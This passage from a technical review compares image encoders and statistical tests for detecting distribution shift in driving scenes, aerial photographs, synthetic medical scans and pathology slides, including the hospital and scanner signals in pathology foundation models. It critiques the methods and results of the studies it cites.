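where the determinant corrects for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes the space around $f$. To keep this computable, each layer of the flow splits its input into halves $x_1$ and $x_2$. It leaves $x_1$ alone and replaces $x_2$ with $x_2\odot\exp(s(x_1))+t(x_1)$, where $s$ and $t$ are small networks and $\odot$ multiplies number by number. The logarithm of the layer's determinant is then just the sum of the numbers in $s(x_1)$. Other layers reorder the numbers, so that all of them eventually change. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) lists a further advantage, that one can tune a flow on familiar data alone, without examples of the shift.

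The choice of detector can reverse the ranking of the encoders. One of the test sets consists of Cityscapes scenes into which an image generator painted unfamiliar objects. The FPR95 values on it, where lower is better, were:

| Encoder | One-class SVM | Gaussian mixture | Normalizing flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
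| DINOv2, ViT-L/14 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Grounding DINO is the worst encoder in the table with the support vector machine but by far the best with the flow. But the flow did worse than the Gaussian mixture on DINO's embeddings here, and on a set of real road hazards it raised the FPR95 of CLIP's largest ResNet from 0.23 to 0.37.

This makes it hard to predict how well a two-sample test would do with the same encoder. MMD with a Gaussian kernel uses distances between whole embeddings, so it is closer to the similarity scores than to a flow. On the painted objects, Grounding DINO's average-similarity score had an FPR95 of 0.83. MMD can add up weak evidence over a window, but the 0.02 is not evidence that it would find these objects easily.

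Grounding DINO's advantage may also come partly from the use of several layers, not only from its training. An ImageNet-trained Swin-B with a flow scored 0.53 on the same images, but Keser and colleagues joined features from the last three layers of Grounding DINO's encoder, a step they describe for no other encoder. Earlier layers may contain detail that is missing from the last one.

### Fog, rain and darkness

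Keser and colleagues count weather and lighting as covariate shift, because the street still contains the same kinds of objects. They tested two densities of synthetic fog on Cityscapes images, and real fog from ACDC, a collection that pairs each picture in bad weather with a clear one of the same place. For ACDC, the reference set was its own clear pictures. With a Gaussian mixture, the FPR95 values were:

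| Encoder | Light synthetic fog | Denser synthetic fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| DINOv2, ViT-L/14 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

DINOv2 missed most of the foggy images. Learning from altered copies of images may explain this only partly, since DINO also learned from them and did much better. The two models also differ in training data and method, and DINOv2's training collection included Cityscapes and ACDC. On denser fog, the ViT-L/14 was also the weakest of the four DINOv2 encoders, and the others scored between 0.66 and 0.73.

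Detection results for rain depend on how the test set depicts it. The synthetic version puts drops on the camera lens, and Grounding DINO with a flow detected nearly all of those images. On ACDC's rain images, the same combination had an FPR95 of 0.35. Keser and colleagues note that these images show the effects of rain, such as wet roads, rather than falling rain. The best result on them, 0.14, came from CLIP's largest ResNet with a one-class support vector machine, one of the simpler detectors. ACDC is the better guide to performance on the road, and its paired locations also make it unlikely that a detector is responding to a new place instead of the weather.

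### An ordinary ResNet and the monitored network

Some of Keser and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that foundation models clearly outperform other encoders. On denser fog, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels had a lower FPR95 with a Gaussian mixture than CLIP's ResNet-50 (0.28 against 0.47). With a flow, the ImageNet network scored 0.25, but they report both 0.53 and 0.23 for CLIP on the same fog, so it is unclear which did better. On real road hazards, the ImageNet network did much worse (0.62, against 0.36 for CLIP with a mixture), but a larger ImageNet transformer with a flow did about as well as CLIP's ViT-L/14 (0.42 and 0.41). The clearest advantage in the study comes from one particular combination, Grounding DINO with a flow.

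GradNorm, the strongest rival on fog, uses no separate encoder. It scores an image from the activations and gradients (the adjustments that a training step would make to the weights) of the monitored network itself, here a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes. Its AUROC was 0.98 on denser fog and 0.99 on synthetic raindrops, but 0.45 on the painted objects, slightly worse than guessing. Keser and colleagues suggest that GradNorm responds to changes across the whole image, which an inserted object doesn't produce.

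This partly supports the earlier argument that a monitor built on the network it monitors shares that network's blind spots, but it also shows that such a monitor can detect some shifts very well. Access to the network is not enough for good detection, since six other methods that use the same network had AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.69 on fog. A carmaker that buys its perception software from a supplier may not have access to the network.

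### New objects or a new dataset

The real road hazards come from Lost and Found, a collection of street scenes with small obstacles on the road. Keser and colleagues treat it as semantic shift alone because they consider its camera setup and surroundings similar to those of Cityscapes. However, the surroundings differ more than this suggests. According to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), the scenes were recorded around Stuttgart, typically in housing areas, parking lots and industrial areas, with irregular road surfaces and changes in lighting. An encoder could therefore flag an image because it shows a parking lot, even if the embedding contains no information about the obstacle.

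*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the obstacles in Lost and Found cover 0.11% of the image on average. If the image is shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input size of CLIP's ViT-B/16, an average obstacle covers about 55 pixels, roughly a fifth of one of the encoder's 16 × 16 patches. Yet the encoder, combined with a Gaussian mixture, flagged two-thirds of the Lost and Found images. Whole-image embeddings of chest X-rays retained almost no trace of small patches, so the scenery probably accounts for a good part of this success.

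*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) notes that some obstacles in Lost and Found, such as children and bicycles, belong to classes that Cityscapes already contains. If a detector flags scenes with these obstacles as often as scenes with unknown objects, it is detecting the change of dataset. Stretches of the same roads without any obstacle would be an even better control.

The images with painted objects avoid this problem because their scenes are the familiar Cityscapes ones. With a Gaussian mixture, 18 of the 19 encoders missed a larger share of these images than of Lost and Found, which is consistent with unfamiliar scenery making Lost and Found easier to detect. But most of the CLIP encoders had a slightly higher AUROC on the painted objects, and the objects also differ between the two datasets, so the comparison doesn't establish whether scenery affects the results.

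Painting objects into a scene introduces its own confounder. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) describes using the Stable Diffusion image generator to produce a square picture containing the object, which software then resizes and pastes into the street scene. Curators picked the 656 most realistic of 23,040 results by eye, but encoders can record traces of resizing that people don't notice. The 0.02 for Grounding DINO may therefore reflect the editing as well as the objects.

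de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, built a control for this into their own test images. They painted in ordinary cars and people in the same way as the unfamiliar objects, so that a detector of synthetic pixels would flag both. Keser and colleagues have no such control.

Their two remaining collections combine new objects with a new setting, and most encoders detected both collections almost perfectly. One contains photographs of roads in India. The other is the obstacle part of the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* benchmark, whose images differ strongly from Cityscapes in general appearance, as de Jorge and colleagues point out. Because the setting changed along with the objects, near-perfect scores on these images are weak evidence of sensitivity to the objects.

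### Segmentation quality on Indian roads

To test whether the scores are related to errors, Keser and colleagues ran segmentation models, which label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. The models were trained on Cityscapes and tested on images from India. The researchers measured quality by *mean intersection over union* (mIoU), which divides the area where the predicted and true regions of a class overlap by the total area the two regions cover, then averages over the classes.

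They ranked the Indian images by their density under Grounding DINO with a flow, and kept only the most familiar ones:

| Images kept | mIoU, ResNet-50 | mIoU, ResNet-101 | mIoU, MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58 | 45.85 | 34.22 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.73 | 46.81 | 35.40 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.86 | 48.35 | 36.59 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.38 | 50.52 | 38.36 |

All three models did better on images closer to their training data, even though the encoder had no access to the models, so the ranking gives some information about their errors. But the monitor would have been useless as an alarm here. Its FPR95 on the Indian images was 0, so at the usual threshold it would have flagged practically every one, including the quarter on which the models did best.

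The gain of about six points for the ResNet-50 also required discarding three-quarters of the images. Keser and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes a perfect fallback, such as a driver who always takes over safely. Familiar images may also be easier to segment, for example because they show emptier roads. Ranking the images by the segmentation model's own confidence would have shown whether the encoder adds anything. Keser and colleagues didn't measure segmentation quality in fog, so it is unknown whether the fog that DINOv2 missed made segmentation worse.

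Dadalto and colleagues found a closer link between detection score and accuracy for a classifier of everyday photographs. They gradually corrupted the images and averaged their combined score over the latest 64. Across 19 kinds of corruption, the correlation between this average and the classifier's accuracy was 0.96. A high correlation is expected when damage only increases during a run, because any score that responds to the damage will change as accuracy falls, and even their weakest detector reached 0.81.

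### Windows of aerial photographs

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz ran single-image scores and window tests on the same shift. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to another, using only the classes shared by both. The shift lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 98.21% to 84.37%. They took the features from the classifier itself, not from a separate encoder.

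Six single-image methods had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77 and FPR95 values between 0.83 and 0.88, so they missed more than four-fifths of the shifted images. Tests on windows of images did better, and most improved as the window grew from 16 to 64 images. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions, had a consistently high detection rate even with 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, rarely detected the shift in small windows.

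Much of the advantage of windows comes from pooling images. The best single-image method by FPR95 flags 17% of shifted images and 5% of familiar ones. An alarm that required at least three flags in a window of 16 images would detect this shift about half the time, with a false-alarm rate of 4%. A test that uses the full distribution of the features can do better. But Almansour and Tonguz define the detection rate on shifted windows only, so it doesn't measure false alarms, and a test that raises alarms too easily would also score well.

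The single-image methods took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image. The timings for the window tests leave out the wait for the window to fill. For a drone that takes one photograph a second, that wait is 16 seconds for the smallest window and about a minute for the largest. A car or drone can run both kinds of monitor on the same embeddings. It can use a strict threshold on single images to catch the most unusual scenes at once, and a window test to detect changes, such as light fog, that are too weak to show in any one picture.

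## General or medical encoders for comparing sets of medical images

In the comparison by Roschewitz and colleagues, an encoder trained on everyday photographs did at least as well as one trained on medical images. Most of the debate over which kind of encoder to use comes from a related field, the evaluation of image generators. Privacy rules make patients' scans hard to share, so researchers train generators to produce synthetic scans and then measure how far the synthetic set is from the real one. They usually measure this with a Fréchet distance between embeddings, which depends heavily on the encoder.

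### The Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance treats each set of embeddings as a bell-shaped cloud and compares the centres and shapes of the two clouds. If the sets have means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2$, it is

$$\mathrm{FD}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The FID, which reacted so strongly to JPEG compression, is this distance computed with an ImageNet network called InceptionV3.

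When the embedding is a single number with standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula reduces to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$. The reference values from the MMD example, 0, 1, 2, have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. A window of 2, 3, 4 has mean 3 and the same standard deviation, so the distance is 4. A window of −4, 1, 6 has the same mean as the reference set but a standard deviation of 5, so the distance is 16, although MMD with a linear kernel did not detect this change. The Fréchet distance depends only on means and covariances. *Assessing the Distributional Fidelity of Synthetic Chest X-rays* (2025) notes that it is therefore often insensitive to differences in the tails, which MMD with a Gaussian kernel can detect.

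The estimated Fréchet distance is above zero on average even when both sets of images come from the same distribution, whereas the unbiased estimate of MMD² averages zero. In one dimension, with a standard deviation of 1, the estimated distance between two such sets of 100 images averages about 0.03. This bias shrinks as the samples grow, and its size depends on the encoder. In *HistoFID*, Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) split one archive of breast-tissue images into two halves and measured distances between them ranging from 5.9 to 175.2 across six encoders. A common remedy is to divide the distance of interest by the distance between two halves of the real data.

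Dividing puts the encoders on a similar scale, but they can still rank two sets differently by closeness to the real one. Suppose two properties of an image matter, sharpness and lung shape, and both encoders record them perfectly. Generator A is off by 2 units in sharpness and 1 in shape, and generator B by 1 in sharpness and 2 in shape, with the right spread in both. An encoder that triples sharpness puts A at a distance of $6^2+1^2=37$ and B at $3^2+2^2=13$. One that triples shape puts A at 13 and B at 37, which reverses the ranking.

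### Experts' ratings of synthetic scans

By 2023 some researchers had begun to replace InceptionV3 with networks trained on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million labelled CT, MRI and ultrasound images. In *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023) tested whether this brought the distances closer to experts' judgment. They trained 16 generators, four each on liver CT, chest X-rays, brain MRI and heart MRI. The four generators for each image type differed in augmentation, which alters images so that a generator can learn from fewer of them. The researchers then computed embeddings with 11 networks. Four designs each had an ImageNet and a RadImageNet version, and the other three networks were trained only on ImageNet.

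Five specialists with medical degrees looked at 20 images per generator, half of them real, guessed which were real, and rated each for realism from 1 to 3. For liver CT, the results were:

| Augmentation | Rating gap, real minus synthetic | Synthetic images taken for real | Relative distance, ImageNet InceptionV3 | Relative distance, RadImageNet InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 20% | 1.48 | 3.67 |
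| ADA | 0.52 | 24% | 1.24 | 1.89 |
| APA | 0.82 | 10% | 1.37 | 2.22 |
| DiffAugment | 0.22 | 34% | 0.78 | 4.67 |

The specialists found DiffAugment's images the most realistic. These images also ranked first with all seven ImageNet networks, but last with three of the four RadImageNet networks. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the case for medical pretraining, because RadImageNet contains about 300,000 CT scans, so its networks had been trained on images of the same kind.

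The chest X-ray results are less clear. Three radiologists ranked the four generators after seeing 35 synthetic X-rays from each, and all seven ImageNet networks gave the same order. But the five specialists' ratings put the ADA generator last, as did the RadImageNet InceptionV3, while the radiologists had put it second. Each specialist saw only ten synthetic images per generator, so the ratings are noisy. RadImageNet also contains no X-rays.

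Woodland and colleagues found a correlation of 0.475 over 16 generators between the experts' ratings and distances from one ImageNet network, the self-supervised SwAV. They call this correlation significant, but its p-value of 0.064 misses their own threshold of 0.05. They give stronger evidence that the RadImageNet rankings are erratic than that any ImageNet ranking is correct.

The brain MRI results may even count in favour of the medical networks. Training on these scans diverged, and the RadImageNet InceptionV3 put the DiffAugment generator at a relative distance of 1,551, against 36 to 54 for the other three generators. The ImageNet version put all four between 37 and 46, and the specialists rated DiffAugment's images slightly more realistic than real ones. The medical network may have detected a real fault that the specialists missed, in which case it would have been the better monitor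 despite disagreeing with their ratings.

### Hand-defined measurements

*Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (Konz, Osuala and colleagues, 2024) describes each image by 464 *radiomic features*, measurements with fixed formulas, instead of using a learned encoder. Some features summarise brightness and others texture, for example by counting how often pixels of two given brightness levels lie side by side. The software computes many of these features again after filters have separated coarse structure from fine detail. FRD is the logarithm of the square root of the Fréchet distance between two sets of these features.

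They first tested whether the features could identify single images from another source by their distance from the average reference image. The AUROC values were:

| Change of source | ImageNet | RadImageNet | Radiomic features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI, another scanner manufacturer | 0.43 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Brain MRI, another type of sequence | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Lumbar spine, MRI instead of CT | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
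| Abdomen, CT instead of MRI | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

The breast scans matter most for monitoring because radiologists can barely see the difference between manufacturers, whereas CT and MRI are easy to tell apart without a statistical test. Konz and colleagues attribute the perfect score to the measurements of fine detail. Because the score was achieved on single images, it suggests that the scanner or its software leaves a detectable trace in every image.

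The learned features may still encode differences between scanners despite their low scores on breast MRI. An AUROC of 0.35 means that images from the other manufacturer were usually closer to the average than images from the reference manufacturer. If the embeddings of the two groups had the same distribution, the value would be near 0.5. A two-sample test on the same RadImageNet embeddings might detect the change, because it responds to differences in either direction. However, the images are slices from far fewer patients, so differences between patients could explain part of the result.

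Konz and colleagues also compared the distances with performance on real tasks. They used six networks that translate images from one source to another, such as MRI to CT, and checked how well existing diagnostic models worked on the translated images. A useful distance should be large where performance is poor, giving a correlation near −1. The average correlation was −0.43 for FRD, −0.36 for the distance on RadImageNet features, and −0.17 for FID. On segmentation tasks, excluding the difficult abdominal scans, the RadImageNet distance had the strongest correlation at −0.70, followed by FRD at −0.58 and FID at −0.34. For the spine, the network with the best FID produced images that had visibly lost bone structure, and it had the worst segmentation score of the six.

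The two learned encoders ranked in the opposite order when their distances were compared with human ratings. Three experienced readers rated 90 synthetic mammograms. Both FID and the RadImageNet distance tended to be larger for images the readers found more realistic, which is the wrong direction, and the tendency was stronger for RadImageNet. FRD correlated with the ratings in the right direction, at about −0.65, but over only six groups of images, where even −0.8 would fall just short of significance.

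The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. ImageNet features did better than RadImageNet features when the standard was people's judgments of realism, and worse when it was based on diagnostic models. Both teams suggest this may be because a network trained to find disease concentrates on small regions, which contribute little to an image's overall look. A hospital that wants the distance to reflect its model's accuracy should give more weight to the task-based result. But every medical network in these comparisons was trained with labels, which Roschewitz and colleagues found makes subtle shifts harder to detect.

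### Newer encoders

Self-supervised and vision-language encoders have since replaced these networks in much of medical imaging. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the retinal encoder RETFound with CLIP, DINOv2 and InceptionV3 on synthetic retinal images. Seven distances based on these four encoders ranked the image generators in much the same order.

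Different encoders also gave similar results when their distances were misleading. Wu and colleagues added synthetic images of glaucoma to a classifier's training data, using ten versions of one generator. The closer a version's images were to real ones by any of the distances, the less they tended to help the classifier. The rank correlation in this wrong direction was 0.64 for RETFound and 0.69 for all the other encoders. For two other generators, no distance was significantly related to how much the images helped. The ten versions ranged from very poor to good, which makes it easy for encoders to agree, so the result is only weak evidence about subtle differences.

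Bhat and colleagues compared two real archives of breast tissue images, their own and the public American collection TCGA, which is closer to monitoring. With InceptionV3, the distance between the archives was 16.3 times the distance between two halves of one archive. The ratio was 17.4 for CONCH and 16.6 for Phikon-v2, both pathology encoders, but only 7.3 to 7.8 for three other pathology encoders trained on very large collections of tissue images. A pathology encoder can thus be as sensitive as the ImageNet-trained InceptionV3 or less than half as sensitive, so knowing that an encoder is medical isn't enough to predict its sensitivity.

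These ratios depend on the sample size, which was 25,000 images per side. If the distance between halves came entirely from sampling noise, cutting the sample to 2,500 images per side would reduce a ratio of 16.3 to about 2.5 and one of 7.3 to about 1.6. The less sensitive encoders would be the first to miss the shift as the sample shrank. The archives also differed in tissue and stains, which makes this shift easy to detect. Bhat and colleagues also found a reversal, in which one of two generators scored better with InceptionV3 and the other scored better with all five pathology encoders.

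In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested 15 encoders on images of white blood cells. They trained a linear classifier on each encoder's embeddings of images from one source and applied it to images from others. DinoBloom-L, an encoder made for blood cells, ranked first on the original source but tenth on the most different one, even though its pretraining had included that source. There, another blood-cell encoder, RedDino, ranked first, and the general encoder DINOv2-B ranked third.

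This ranking doesn't necessarily apply to monitoring, which needs embeddings that respond to a new scanner. The main measurable effect of the new source was a change in the average embedding, which MMD detects easily. Artificial stain changes did not reproduce the failure, so a hospital that tests a monitor only on artificially altered images could misjudge how it will respond to a real scanner.

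### Which encoder to use for monitoring

Medical pretraining clearly helps encoders recognise disease. In *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026), RAD-DINO and BiomedCLIP, a vision-language encoder trained on figures and captions from medical articles, classified pneumonia better than DINOv2. General encoders also perform poorly on images that look nothing like photographs. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) found DINOv3 strong on X-rays and CT but much weaker on tissue slides, electron microscopy and PET. Medical models are also much better at describing in words how image sets differ.

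For shift detection, this advantage should matter most when the disease itself changes. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) scored single images with a small general encoder. The AUROC was 0.93 for detecting a change of scanner in pathology and 0.94 for detecting children's X-rays among adults', but only 0.59 for distinguishing one broad class of skin lesion from others. The reference set of skin images was small, and they didn't test a medical encoder, so we don't know whether one would do better.

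Both general and medical encoders have trouble with very small findings. Muthyala and colleagues inserted tiny patches into chest X-rays, and the whole-image embeddings of three medical encoders (RAD-DINO, BiomedCLIP and MedSigLIP) and two general ones (DINOv2 and DINOv3) lost them. For such findings, how the encoder condenses an image into one embedding matters more than whether it was trained on X-rays. Fréchet distances have the same weakness. In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) found that the common ones were insensitive to distorted tumour boundaries in brain MRI.

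One argument for a general encoder is that Roschewitz and colleagues had good results with one in detecting changes in image acquisition. Another is that a medical encoder's pretraining data may overlap with the monitored model's training data. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that RAD-DINO's pretraining included 368,960 images from MIMIC-CXR and 223,648 from CheXpert. Many chest X-ray models are trained on the same two collections. If the reference set comes from one of them, the encoder might embed images from its pretraining differently from new ones, and the monitor would report a shift that isn't there.

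The evidence that encoders perform differently on images from their pretraining is mixed. In one test, a classifier built on RAD-DINO had an accuracy of 96.4% on images from the encoder's pretraining and 93.5% on others. In a second test, its balanced accuracy was lower on the pretraining images (61.9% against 66.9%). A general encoder's pretraining data can also overlap with the test data, as DINOv2's did with the driving scenes. A hospital can check for this effect by comparing images that were in the pretraining data with images from the same source and period that were not. The two sets should not differ, so a detected difference would suggest that pretraining affected the result.

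Results on synthetic images apply only partly to monitoring. They show that the choice of encoder can change which of two sets looks closer to the reference, so a hospital shouldn't compare the sizes of two shifts using only one encoder. But agreement with human judgment is the wrong standard for a monitor, because it has to detect a new scanner even if radiologists can't see the difference. Generators also make errors that scanners don't, such as impossible anatomy, and an encoder that detects those well may be poor at detecting a change of scanner manufacturer.

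The Fréchet distance is poorly suited to monitoring. A window of 500 images is too small to estimate the covariance matrix of 2,048-dimensional embeddings, and Konz and colleagues found that both FID and the RadImageNet version became unstable in small samples. FRD stayed stable down to ten images, apparently because a few features dominate it. MMD doesn't require a covariance estimate, so a hospital can keep its MMD test and run a second test on radiomic features. This extends the earlier advice to measure brightness and sharpness directly.

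There is no settled choice of encoder in practice. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) describes a chest X-ray monitor built on MedImageInsight, a medical encoder. *M3-Score* (2026) repeats Woodland and colleagues' warning about medical pretraining but uses a radiology encoder. *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026) compared encoders for training generators and found that one made for abdominal CT was best on abdominal CT, but on brain MRI the broad BiomedCLIP beat one made for brain MRI. A hospital with stored images from two scanners can choose an encoder by mixing the images in known proportions and counting how often each encoder detects the change with windows of the size the hospital plans to use.

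## Pathology encoders that reveal the hospital

Making a tissue image takes more preparation than making an X-ray, and each step affects how the image looks. A laboratory soaks the tissue in a fixative to preserve it, cuts a slice a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, stains it, and scans the glass slide. The usual stains, haematoxylin and eosin, colour cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. According to *The accuracy–utility gap*, the time in the fixative, the staining protocol and the thickness of the slice all alter the tissue's appearance. A thicker slice, for example, takes up more stain and looks darker. The scanner's optics, colour calibration and image compression alter the appearance further. A laboratory that keeps to one routine and one scanner therefore gives all its images a common look.

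A change of scanner alone can greatly reduce a model's performance. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, trained networks to find dividing cells in breast cancer images from four scanners. The F1 score, which falls with both missed cells and false detections, averaged 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner and 0.325 when they came from different ones. A standard measure of the distance between the scanners' images did not reflect these drops in F1.

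### The robustness index

A scanned slide is too large for an encoder, so software cuts it into small patches and computes an embedding for each. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined which patches end up close together. Their *robustness index* takes the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch, counts those with the same cancer type, and divides by the number from the same hospital:

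$$R=\frac{\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{50}\mathbf 1(y_j=y_i)}{\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{50}\mathbf 1(c_j=c_i)}.$$

Here $y$ is the cancer type, $c$ is the hospital, and $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a breast cancer patch from hospital A has these neighbours:

| | From hospital A | From other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 5 |
| Other cancers | 10 | 5 |

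If 35 of each patch's neighbours share its cancer type and 40 share its hospital, the index is 35/40, or 0.875. A value above 1 means that neighbours share a cancer type more often than a hospital.

The test set contained 2,000 patches from TCGA, covering five cancer types and five medical centres. An encoder that placed these patches at random would also score about 1, because two randomly chosen patches share a cancer type 21% of the time and a centre 21% of the time. The index therefore compares the cancer-type and centre signals without measuring how strong either one is.

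Of the ten pathology encoders tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A linear classifier could still identify the hospital from the embeddings of all ten, with 93% to 99% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 69% on an eleventh, smaller model, which its developers had trained on a single type of tissue to be more robust. However, that model's embeddings were also the worst for recognising cancer types (49%, against 69% to 83% for the others).

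The hospital signal also caused diagnostic errors. When a nearest-neighbour classifier built on Phikon-v2 chose the wrong cancer type, the closest patches of that type came from the same hospital as the misclassified patch more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

### PathoROB and attempts to remove the mark

In the example above, 30 of the 50 neighbours share both cancer type and hospital, so they count on both sides of the fraction and pull it towards 1. PathoROB, a later benchmark by Kömen and colleagues with images from 34 medical centres, leaves them out. Its index uses only the neighbours that set biology against hospital:

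$$\mathrm{RI}=\frac{SO}{SO+OS},$$

where $SO$ counts neighbours with the same biology from another hospital, and $OS$ counts those with other biology from the same hospital. The example patch has 5 of the first kind and 10 of the second, so its index is 5/15, or 0.33. This scale runs from 0 to 1, with the balance at 0.5, and its values are not comparable with those of de Jong and colleagues.

In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) report that 20 encoders scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that encoders trained on more data tended to score higher. Kömen and colleagues also tried *stain normalization*, which recolours each image to match a reference slide, and *batch correction*, which adjusts the embeddings to reduce systematic differences between hospitals. Even together, these methods did not eliminate the drop in performance from one hospital to another. Laboratories probably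 differ in more than colour, such as in image sharpness and slice thickness. A monitor that normalizes stains before computing embeddings may therefore still raise alarms about a new laboratory.

### A margin for every image

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (July 2026) pointed out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that PathoROB's index leaves out many images. They worked mainly with Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node images that researchers also use to test tumour classifiers. Their version contained patches from two Dutch hospitals, and a patch's 11 nearest neighbours usually shared both its hospital and its label (tumour or normal). Such a patch contributes nothing to the index. With every encoder, fewer than half of the patches contributed.

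Their measure searches as far as necessary to find the five nearest patches of each informative kind. If $d_{SO}$ and $d_{OS}$ are the average distances to the two groups, the patch's margin is

$$\frac{d_{OS}-d_{SO}}{d_{OS}+d_{SO}}.$$

If matching tissue from the other hospital lies at an average distance of 0.3 and different tissue from the same hospital at 0.2, the margin is −0.1/0.5, or −0.2. A negative margin means that the hospital affects the distance between embeddings more than the tissue does.

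Across 20 pathology encoders, the median margin on Camelyon ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH, and 13 encoders had a positive median. No encoder was robust on every patch, and even with Virchow2, 13% of the patches had a margin of zero or less. The margins were higher on two other collections, but the encoders ranked in much the same order. When Grisi and colleagues strengthened the correlation between diagnosis and hospital in the training data, classifiers that used encoders with higher margins lost less accuracy on balanced test data.

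They also measured how often a nearest-neighbour classifier could identify the hospital. Its accuracy was between 91% and 100%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two hospitals. Accuracy fell as the margin rose (rank correlation −0.94), so the more robust encoders revealed the hospital less often, but even Virchow2 revealed it 96% of the time. A general DINOv2 encoder, trained on ordinary photographs, revealed it 91% of the time, so an encoder can reveal the hospital without being trained on tissue.

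### Fine-tuning against the hospital signal

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, another study from July 2026, reduced the hospital signal by training existing encoders a little further. Across ten encoders, the average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87:

| Encoder | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 |
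| Prov-GigaPath | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Phikon | 0.48 | 0.63 |

The change is clearest in Phikon-v2's embeddings of Camelyon patches from five hospitals. Filiot and colleagues clustered the embeddings and compared the clusters with the hospitals, using a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. After fine-tuning, agreement with the hospital fell from 0.46 to 0.01, while agreement with the presence of cancer rose from 0.00 to 0.67. None of the five hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the embeddings from three hospitals with the same model of scanner formed a single group, while those from the two hospitals with other scanners each formed their own. Much of the hospital signal in this collection may therefore come from the scanner.

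The encoders remained at least as useful for diagnosis. The average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose for all ten, from 54.9 to 56.6, though a few encoders got slightly worse on other benchmarks.

Filiot and colleagues describe their method only as lightweight and label-free. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a method that trains small added layers to match images of the same spot of tissue under different scanners and stains. This is contrastive learning in which the alteration is a real change of scanner or stain, so the encoder learns to discard information about both.

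### New laboratories and changes in disease

A strong hospital signal makes a switch to a new laboratory easy to detect. Filiot and colleagues found that changing the scanner moves the encoder H-Optimus-0's embeddings by a nearly constant amount, which MMD detects easily. Virchow2's 96% accuracy on Camelyon gives a rough idea of the size of the hospital signal. If that accuracy came from a difference along one direction, the two hospitals would be about 3.4 standard deviations apart, and a test along that direction would need only a handful of independent images to detect a complete switch.

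The same signal can mask a change in disease. Suppose a monitor receives slides from two laboratories. The squared distance between the laboratories' average embeddings is 1, and the squared distance between tumour and normal tissue is 0.1. With a linear kernel, the two differences contribute additively to MMD² if they lie in orthogonal directions. A 10-percentage-point rise in the second laboratory's share of the slides then contributes $0.1^2\times 1=0.01$, while a tripling of the share of tumour patches from 10% to 30% contributes $0.2^2\times 0.1=0.004$. A routine change in where the slides come from therefore affects MMD² more than a tripling of tumour patches. With an encoder for which the two distances are reversed, the laboratory change contributes 0.001 and the tumour change contributes 0.04, so the change in disease is easier to detect.

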